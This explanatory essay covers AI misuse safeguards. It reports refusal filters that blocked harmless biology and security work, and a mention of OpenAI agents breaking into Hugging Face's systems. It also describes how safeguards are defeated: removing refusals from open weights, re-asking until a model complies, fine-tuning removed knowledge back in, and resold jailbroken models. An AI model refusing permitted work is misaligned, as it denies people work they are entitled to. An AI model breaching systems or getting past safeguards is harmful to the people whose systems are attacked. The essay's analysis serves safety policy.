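Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners are drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Assessors can raise the score if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

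If a jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, the scoring stops at CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

By Anthropic's account of its tests, Amazon's bypass would also score zero, so a government that had accepted the scale in June would have had no reason to act on the bypass. This could suggest that the scale is sensible or that the company wrote it to suit itself, though Amazon's involvement makes the second reading a little less likely. A bigger limitation is that the scale rates a jailbreak by what it is known to unlock, while the officials were also worried about what a more skilled user might unlock with it. The scale's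 closest measure of that risk is breadth, which nobody can score until someone has tried the technique on many tasks.

### Who decided what Fable 5 refuses?

SpeechMap's essay, drafted with help from Fable 5 itself, makes the main case against how the suspension ended. Anthropic and the government negotiated the new filter in private, with no published standard and no way for users to appeal. Users can't tell which refusals Anthropic chose and which the government required. In biology, for example, outsiders can't tell whether officials asked for nothing, would have asked but found the existing filter strict enough, or asked for limits the filter already met. SpeechMap wants companies to publish refusal statistics by topic, and every government demand to be made public along with the authority behind it.

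Members of Congress raised related concerns. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler confirmed that his bureau had sent the letter without an interagency review and said that none was required. A June executive order had set up a voluntary process under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that process, which makes it less voluntary. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

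SpeechMap also predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully loosen the cybersecurity filter, which seems wrong. The next version, Fable 5.1, came out on 1 September, and MacRumors (2026) reports that programmers using it should see about 60% fewer cybersecurity false alarms. Some of that reduction may only undo the extra blocking added in July. The government may also have agreed to the change privately, which would support SpeechMap's other complaint, since the public still can't tell who decided.

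### The narrower biology filter

Anthropic changed the biology filter sooner. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that a revised classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could then explain lab results, discuss symptoms and help with biology lessons. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use it for most of their research.

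If the mix of requests in the test was typical, at least 85% of the biology questions that Fable 5 had refused since launch were ones that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not say how often such requests get through, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter became more accurate or just more lenient. The rewritten rules do suggest that at least some of the gain is accuracy.

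Anthropic has kept the two sets of rules for later models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, and only American companies and individuals in Anthropic's trusted access programmes can use Mythos 5.1. A new Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved scientists use its biology abilities. The public version is now Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). The public filters have become less intrusive since July, but biologists who want help designing a molecule and security testers who want a working exploit still have to prove who they are.

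## Removing or withholding the capability itself

Governments and developers can limit computing power before training, choose the training data, delete knowledge from the finished model, or choose who may use it, rather than filter its answers.

### Limits on computing power

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips, so a government that controls the chips can limit what a developer can build. The United States has tried this with China. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls barred Chinese developers from the most advanced AI processors, which forced them to get more out of the chips they had. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," said Yutong Zhang, president of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

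A compute limit is very blunt. The same compute makes a model better at medicine, translation and hacking, so the limit holds back all three.

A limit on computing also weakens as developers become more efficient. According to The Decoder, Moonshot says the design of Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, delivers 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of computing. Intelligence has no agreed unit, but if the figure is roughly right, a government would have to cut the permitted computing to about 40% of its old level to have the same effect. Developers may also evade the controls. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). K3 scored close to Fable 5 on popular benchmarks, so the controls did not stop Moonshot from building a strong model, though it might have built a stronger one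 without them.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Data filtering is more selective because it removes only material on a dangerous subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter checked training documents in two stages. The first searched for key terms that an AI model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on risky topics. Any document with two or more of these terms went to the second stage, a classifier that judged what the text was actually about. Over 90% of documents passed the first stage and needed no further check, so the classifier used less than 1% of the computing that training did.

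O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase.

The filter greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the risky topics. When the models rated each possible answer without the others shown, they scored no better than chance. The filter looked less effective on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the answer can sometimes be guessed from the wording. In the original version of the test, always picking the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so the researchers dropped the questions that were easiest to guess. The researchers found no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading ability. But these were weak models by 2025 standards, and the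 tests could not show whether a filter would make a much stronger model less useful to a professional biologist.

The filter also left the models able to use dangerous material supplied by someone else. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what its developer filtered out. The researchers reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model. That is fair for a single fact, but less so for a task that involves reading a hundred papers and combining them.

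This weakness could be useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material. It would then control who can use the database, which is easier than working out what each request is for.

### How cheaply someone can put the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it (train it further) on the material its developer removed. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if undoing it takes a lot of fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about risky biology.

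*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) assumes that 10,000 training steps are enough to restore the lost performance, and estimates the computing cost of one such run at about $50. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the harder part. Their own documents and test questions, which were chosen to be fairly harmless, cost over $200,000 to produce. If they are right, the filter works mainly because good training material on weapons is scarce, and it would offer little protection where such material is easy to download.

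Maiwald and colleagues' experiment is close to that case. They studied protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins much as a chatbot learns from text, and which can help design new proteins. They trained models with and without the proteins of viruses. Filtering had more effect on larger models. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without the filter but by only 0.071 with it. The filter made almost no difference on other proteins. But training the largest filtered model on the missing sequences restored its performance for $47 to $79, and public databases hold many such sequences.

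The average also hides differences between virus families. Most of the filter's effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the largest model predicted the effects of mutations almost as well with the filter as without it.

Developers may be able to filter training data more precisely by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Removing words and phrases made the model slightly worse at biology but not at other subjects. It also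 made the model easier to train to refuse medical questions, which is surprising because one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it.

The factor of 7,000 describes how little medicine a model learns from the text that remains. It doesn't apply to an attacker who supplies medical text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested that attack on models with about 1 billion parameters, again using medicine. After ordinary document filtering, 100,000 tokens of medical papers (20 papers, assuming 5,000 tokens each) were enough for the model to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

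Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the deleted medical documents, so that the model got worse at predicting them. The table compares the methods. Loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the right answer, so a rise means the model has got worse compared with an unfiltered one.

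| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Rise in loss on medical questions | Rise in loss on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Word-level filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

Undoing suppression in the largest model takes 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing plain filtering. The ratio was about 3 in the smallest model and grew with model size, though nobody has shown that it would keep growing up to frontier scale. Suppression also does the least damage to the model's knowledge of biology for the amount of medical knowledge it removes. Still, undoing it takes only 2.09 million tokens, or about 420 papers. Suppression counts as undone once the model predicts medical papers as well as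 an unfiltered model does, which is easier than answering medical questions. When the fine-tuning ended, the suppressed model was still worse at answering those questions than the filtered one.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to pay to train it again. A common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when it processes dangerous text, while keeping its activity the same on other text.

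The results rarely last. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, undoing word-level filtering took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. The gap is much smaller in the table above, partly because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that was already filtered. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that further training typically puts a "wrapper" around an ability without removing it, so a little more training brings the ability back.

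Further training can undo a safeguard even by accident. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of dangerous text, quickly stopped working, whereas the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A hospital that adapted an open-weight model to its own records could undo the safeguard in the same way without knowing it was there.

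One advantage of circuit breaking over filtering was that it stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt. Combining the two gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied such a passage. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training models on documents rewritten to include false biology. This often raised the models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology taught them to recognise the subject.

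Unlearning can also damage knowledge the developer wants to keep. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that dangerous science is hard to remove without also removing harmless science, because the two share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures. It proposes putting a marker before dangerous sentences during training instead, so that the model learns to treat them differently. The model keeps the knowledge, so this is an output restriction, and it would be a poor safeguard for a model that anyone can retrain.

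Some researchers train models so that dangerous knowledge is easier to remove later. Selective Gradient Masking, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), steers what a model learns from dangerous text into a designated set of parameters, which the developer can then remove. It needs extra computing, but in tests it removed the target knowledge with less damage to the model's other knowledge than data filtering did. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) uses separate modules that a developer can switch on or off, and its results came close to those of filtering on models of up to 5 billion parameters. If this worked on a frontier model, a company could give virologists a version with the virology module and the public a version without it. A jailbreak of the public version could then extract much less dangerous knowledge than a jailbreak of Fable 5 can.

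### Kimi K3.1 Pro and skills that rest on general ability

Much of this research concerns facts, such as which mutation makes a virus spread more easily. Hacking is different because much of it is skilled programming. Moonshot AI published a useful test of this in October 2026 with its release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training.

As that training went on, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general data and security exercises among the model's training tasks. Moonshot intended to publish the model's weights, so it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

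It then tested versions of the model with and without the removal on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed (released version) | 81.0% |

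The new training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material and by 47.7 points without it, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still solved 81% of the tasks, which matters more to an attacker who can choose among many targets.

The most likely explanation is that writing an exploit takes much the same skills as fixing a difficult bug. Both require understanding unfamiliar code, guessing where it goes wrong, testing the guess and trying again. The filter may also have missed some security material, since an ordinary bug report can look a lot like a vulnerability report. Moonshot also started from K3, so any security knowledge already in K3 presumably remained. Filtering the data from the start of training, as in *Deep Ignorance*, might have reduced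 the model's ability to write exploits more.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach by another developer, which excluded exploit collections, malware source code and attackers' working methods from the training data, then added refusal training. The developer judged Beam's ability on 50 hacking challenges from the testing company Irregular to be "competent but clearly bounded". The report gives no score for a version trained on unfiltered data, so the effect of the filtering is unknown.

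There is also evidence that general ability is not enough to make a model good at hacking. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares related models before and after extra training on coding. Some became clearly better at hacking challenges and others much worse, depending on whether the data taught the security reasoning the challenges required. K3 scored high on popular benchmarks but did much worse than the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5 (TechInformed). But K3 also lagged in mathematics, so the popular benchmarks may have exaggerated its general ability.

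The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. If Moonshot trained K3 on American models' answers, those models' refusals could have kept hacking material out of K3's training data, though this is speculation.

These findings are compatible if security data speeds up learning to hack but enough general training can give a model most of the skill. Filtering would then delay the ability without preventing it. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best for precise knowledge found in a few documents. They contrast such knowledge with tendencies like toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, and other researchers found that filtering for these sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. Hacking skill seems to fall between the two, because it combines facts about particular systems, which a developer can leave out, with an ability to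 reason about code, which a model meant for programmers needs.

Moonshot doesn't claim to have removed the danger. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the company's principle that open weights should not advance the absolute frontier of hacking ability. Maier adds that, by Moonshot's account, K3.1 Pro trails closed models that had been public for at least three months. This comparison leaves out the filters and account monitoring around the closed models, which nobody can impose on a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro. The standard also loosens every time a closed model improves.

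### Restricted release

A developer that can't remove a skill without ruining the model can still choose who uses the model, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies.

Only organisations on the list get the model, and they get it at full strength. Others can still benefit, as Firefox users did when Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in the browser. But Mozilla's access doesn't help a hospital secure software written only for that hospital. The defenders most likely to lose out are small organisations, volunteers who maintain free software, and companies outside the United States, since only Americans can join the programme for Mythos 5.1. Moonshot makes a similar argument for open weights, which it says let more organisations check their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

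*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) goes further and argues that defenders need AI with offensive skill. If so, removing the skill from every model would hurt defenders, and a restricted release is a better compromise because at least some of them get it. Defenders left out of the release are no worse off than before as long as no attacker has an equally good model. Once attackers have one, those defenders are more exposed than the ones who were included and had time to prepare.

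Vetting also has to be accurate, and a trusted organisation can still employ an untrustworthy person or lose a password. Similarly, a doctor in India with a registered scanner can still reveal a fetus's sex.

Knowing who a user is also doesn't settle what that user may do. In February 2026, before it released Mythos Preview, Anthropic refused to give the US government a version of its model without the guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using the model. Anthropic knew who the customer was, so the dispute was entirely about use.

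### Grok's sexualised images

In early 2026, critics argued that the operator of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, should change what the chatbot could do as well as police its output. News outlets had reported that Grok was making sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. French prosecutors opened an investigation, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, treated Grok as subject to legal duties on safe design. X responded by blocking certain prompts in some countries.

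Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* explains why this was inadequate. The usual rules for social networks, under which the company deletes the post and punishes the user, are based on the assumption that users make the content and the company only hosts it. Here the company's own system made the picture and could make another after each deletion. Blocking prompts by country doesn't help much either, because users can hide their location with a VPN, and an image of a British woman made abroad can reach people in Britain within minutes.

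Just Security wants regulators to govern capabilities at the level of the model, but its most concrete demand, that X apply its prompt bans worldwide, only restricts outputs. Grok would still be able to make the images, and a jailbreak could get past the bans. X could go further by removing the feature that edits photographs of real people, though this would also stop users from deleting a stranger from a holiday photo. Or it could leave sexual images out of the training data, as OpenAI did for DALL-E 2. This should make nude images harder to produce. But much of the harmful ability, as with hacking, comes from combining ordinary abilities, so a generator that can draw faces, bodies and swimwear could still produce a humiliating picture.

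Just Security also argues that a capability's legitimate uses are a poor defence if the harm is severe, foreseeable and reducible through proportionate controls. This is persuasive for sexual images of people who didn't consent, because hardly anyone has an honest reason to make them. Just Security suggests that models able to write malware could face similar scrutiny. The argument is weaker for these models if it means removing the underlying skill, because a model needs to be able to find flaws in a program to help people fix them.

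## Competing models, open weights and resold access

A filter or a vetting scheme affects only people who use the model it protects. If Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer a biologist or someone planning a crime, either of them can ask another company's model, download an open-weight one, or buy access to a hosted model from a seller who breaks the developer's terms.

### Customers who leave over refusals

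There is little public evidence of how many customers leave because of refusals. Security researchers complained loudly about Fable 5, but people who complain don't always cancel their subscriptions, and they also choose a model for its price and ability. Anthropic did loosen its biology and cybersecurity filters within three months of the complaints. Fear of losing customers may have sped this up, but Anthropic would probably have narrowed the broad biology filter anyway, since it was a stopgap.

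The incentive to loosen a classifier's threshold is easier to estimate. The example classifier screens 10 million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Moving it from its strictest threshold to the middle one allows about 162,000 more harmless requests and 40 more harmful ones. Suppose that one wrongly blocked request in 1,000 drives away a customer worth $200.

Revenue kept by loosening = 162,000 × 0.001 × $200 = $32,400

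Revenue kept per extra harmful answer = $32,400 ÷ 40 = $810

A developer that cared only about profit would loosen the filter unless it expected each extra harmful answer to cost it more than $810 in fines, lawsuits and lost reputation. The customer figures are invented, but the same calculation with real figures would still leave out the harm those 40 answers might do to people.

Competition also rewards accuracy, because a filter that blocks fewer harmless requests while catching as many harmful ones wins customers without reducing safety. But customers who notice fewer refusals can't tell whether the filter is also catching fewer harmful requests.

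### Safeguards tied to what rivals do

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company decides when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Under a clause in the April 2025 version, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

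The clause has four conditions. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The third condition is easier to meet than it looks, because a second source of a dangerous answer adds little risk if a rival already gives it out. OpenAI could therefore truthfully conclude that loosening was safe, and another company with a similar clause could then point to OpenAI's new level of protection to justify loosening its own. The fourth condition stops each company from dropping below the rival it is responding to, but they can all still move close to the level of the least careful developer.

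When OpenAI adopted the clause, it believed that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Its newer models need the safeguards much more, so using the clause would now matter.

Other developers also judge danger against what is already available. Anthropic does this in its cybersecurity rules and the draft jailbreak-severity scale, as does Moonshot in its rule that open weights should not advance the frontier of hacking ability.

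Each rule is sensible alone, but together they can ratchet up public access to hacking ability. If a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking, Moonshot is free to publish weights that are nearly as good. Once anyone can download those weights, the closed developer has less reason to keep its filter strict. The ability is then available to everyone, even though nobody has broken a rule.

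Still, loosening a filter can be right once rivals offer the same answers. The example filter in the discussion of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff stops being worth having once about 45% of the attackers it blocks can get the answer elsewhere. Honest users can also go elsewhere, which reduces the harm the filter does to them, but switching is often harder for them than for attackers. A hospital, unlike a criminal, may have contracts that forbid it to send its data to an unfamiliar provider.

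### What pushes developers to keep their filters

Governments can impose heavy losses on a developer whose filter is weak. After the US order took Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic brought the model back with a stricter filter, even though customers were already complaining about the old one. At least in June 2026, Anthropic had more to fear from the Commerce Department than from customers who wanted fewer refusals.

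Legal pressure may tighten a filter only where it applies, as when X blocked certain Grok prompts in some countries instead of everywhere.

Some business customers want fewer restrictions on a model, and others want more. A security firm wants a model that will write exploits. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website will be blamed for what it says, so the bank has reason to prefer a cautious model. Business partners can also report a weakness, as Amazon did with Fable 5.

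All these pressures act on companies that run their own models and have something to lose, but they have little effect on someone running a downloaded copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but so far does not cover open ones.

### How far behind open-weight models are

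People who have an open-weight model's weights can often easily reverse its training to refuse harmful requests, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI's testers rarely needed to do this. One of the two models they tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task, but they got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

The main protection is therefore that open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. Researchers usually measure this gap in time. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects similar estimates, including Barry's estimate for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind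 on cyber*. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is the newest comparison on hacking.

| Ability | Open-weight model | Date of comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days | Raschka |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
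| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 4 months | AISI |
| Hacking, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Hacking, long simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | About 5 months | Calculated from AISI |

Kimi K3.1 Pro appears twice on the general index because the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

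Open-weight models seem to lag further behind in hacking than in general capability. Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which may have added to its lag, but GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 trailed by similar amounts.

Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can tune a model to the published questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by roughly 4 to 6 months where the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months where they are private.

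A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI equates the four-month average lag with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### How much time a restriction buys

If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in five months, restricting a closed model can keep the ability from determined attackers for at most about five months. The published lags don't measure this time directly, because they are counted back from an open-weight release to the newest closed model it matches. Measuring how long a restriction lasted requires counting forward from the closed model's release to the first open-weight model that matches it.

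When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, the model matched the general score of Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, and beat that of the original Fable 5, released 148 days earlier, on 9 June. One open-weight release therefore ended the head start of two closed models. Fable 5.2 scored higher still, and as of 3 December no open-weight model had caught up with it.

AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro hacked three new simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, though neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its selected organisations on the same day as Fable 5, so that restriction also provided a delay of at most 148 days before anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

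Whether a 148-day head start is enough depends on how fast defenders work. If a company needs 30 days to fix a flaw that its restricted model finds, and its customers need another 60 to install the fix, the whole process takes 90 days. A 148-day head start would leave 58 days to spare, but a 64-day head start would leave them exposed for the last 26 days.

Publishing a security fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A head start for defenders is therefore worth much less if users receive the fixes slowly.

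Attackers also need somewhere to run the model. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro is built, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Maier. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Someone without a large server would have to rent one, and the rental company could refuse or report them, though it may not know what they are running. This protection also weakens as small models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

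Some security writers conclude that guardrails are already futile or will become so. An article in Lawfare argues that open-weight models have become extremely useful for attacks and that it is too late to contain them. Its example is Kimi 2.5, which came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and did well on structured security tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* predicts that company guardrails won't work in the long term because smaller and cheaper open models will spread.

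That prediction looks right about the long term, but it is a poor reason to drop the guardrails now. Each new closed model is ahead of open-weight models for a time, and defenders have always had the least time to prepare for the abilities of the best one. The prediction is a much better reason to drop a strict filter on an old model once open-weight models have matched it.

### Attacks with cheap models and resold access

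By autumn 2026, attackers were making heavy use of AI. In September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still warning that this might happen. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), written by three officials, described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

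The attackers ran AI agents using software designed for authorised security tests. They got the model for these agents from "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). An API lets programs send requests to a hosted model, and an illegal reseller sells access to it without the developer's permission.

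The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Officials quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) said the agents' tools gave attackers "no new capability". The attacks had, however, become faster, more persistent and cheaper.

Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack by an AI agent at a conference in November. The attacker picked a healthcare organisation in Argentina, asked a model to find a way in, and gave it hardly any further instructions. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a common type of database flaw. Loui said attackers were using older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

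Restrictions on the best models could have done little to stop attacks like this one, because the attacker didn't need one. The rise began about two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, so that model can't have started it. Frontier restrictions matter more when the task is finding unknown flaws, as Mythos Preview helped Mozilla do.

The same evidence could mean that the restrictions were working by pushing attackers towards weaker models and illegal sellers, but lower prices would have the same effect. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far into the network, but an attacker can try it on about 70 networks for the cost of one attempt with Claude. CyberScoop's report doesn't break the attacks down by type of model, so it doesn't show whether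 the restrictions or the prices mattered more.

Resellers pose a different problem from open-weight models, because the developer still runs the model. A reseller stands between the customer and the provider, like a broker for illegal scans. The developer sees one account with requests from many buyers, so it can't easily connect several suspicious requests to one person. If it bans the account, the reseller can open or steal another, and the buyers may hardly notice.

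The classifier that reads each request still works when access is resold, because it doesn't depend on who sent the request. Resale therefore weakens an access restriction more than an output restriction. A stolen login for Mythos 5 would be especially valuable to an attacker because that model vets its users but has no cybersecurity filter. Ordinary accounts do have the filter, so a reseller must also offer a jailbreak if the buyer wants answers that it blocks.

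Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) reported that underground marketplaces were selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI-powered hacking services. Buyers avoid the hours that an expert might need to find a jailbreak, so the average time to break a filter is a poor guide to how long an ordinary criminal has to wait. Reliable figures for the size of this trade are scarce, as they are for illegal scans. A seller may also be passing off an unrestricted open-weight model as a jailbroken frontier one, and a buyer would find it hard to tell.

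### Attempts at a common floor

If every developer had to meet the same minimum standard, none could win customers by dropping below it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy several laws at once, indicates how far governments have moved toward such a standard. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a framework describing how the developer manages, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a public summary of how a company deals with "systemic risks" and protects its models against cyberattack.

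These requirements, as OpenAI describes them, mainly govern how a developer handles risk. They don't list answers that a model must refuse or abilities that it must not have. Under OpenAI's framework, crossing a dangerous capability threshold triggers safeguards. One report assesses whether a model has crossed the threshold, and another describes the safeguards. The company chooses these safeguards, which can be output filters or limits on who gets access.

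Two companies could therefore satisfy the same law with filters of very different strictness, and a customer could still move to the laxer one. The published frameworks make it harder to loosen safeguards quietly. But a regulator that holds OpenAI to its framework also has to accept the clause that lets OpenAI respond to a less careful rival, as long as the company meets the conditions.

A minimum standard for output filters would address this competition more directly. For example, a law could require every hosted model to withstand a set number of hours of expert attempts to extract answers about biological weapons. The developer in the earlier calculation would then have much less to gain by loosening its filter, because its rivals would also need filters strict enough to frustrate customers. However, attacks improve quickly, so the standard would need constant revision. A rule that tested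 only resistance to attack would also give developers no reason to avoid blocking harmless questions. The shared jailbreak scale could help regulators compare failures, but it doesn't set a minimum that a filter has to meet.

Rules about refusals can do little about open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals. A minimum standard for these models would have to limit what they can do or which ones a developer may publish. Either limit would also take useful tools from defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware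 gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Delangue's example is real, but one technology company's defence is little evidence of how a hospital would cope. The choice to restrict an open-weight model also has to be made before its weights are published. Nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening.

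## Where the ultrasound comparison holds and where it fails

Someone who wants to sell illegal scans has to find and pay for an ultrasound machine, whereas anyone with enough storage can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free. Most of the other differences make a model on a company's own servers easier to police than a sonographer.

| Feature | Fetal sex | Answers from a frontier model | Easier to restrict |
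|---|---|---|---|
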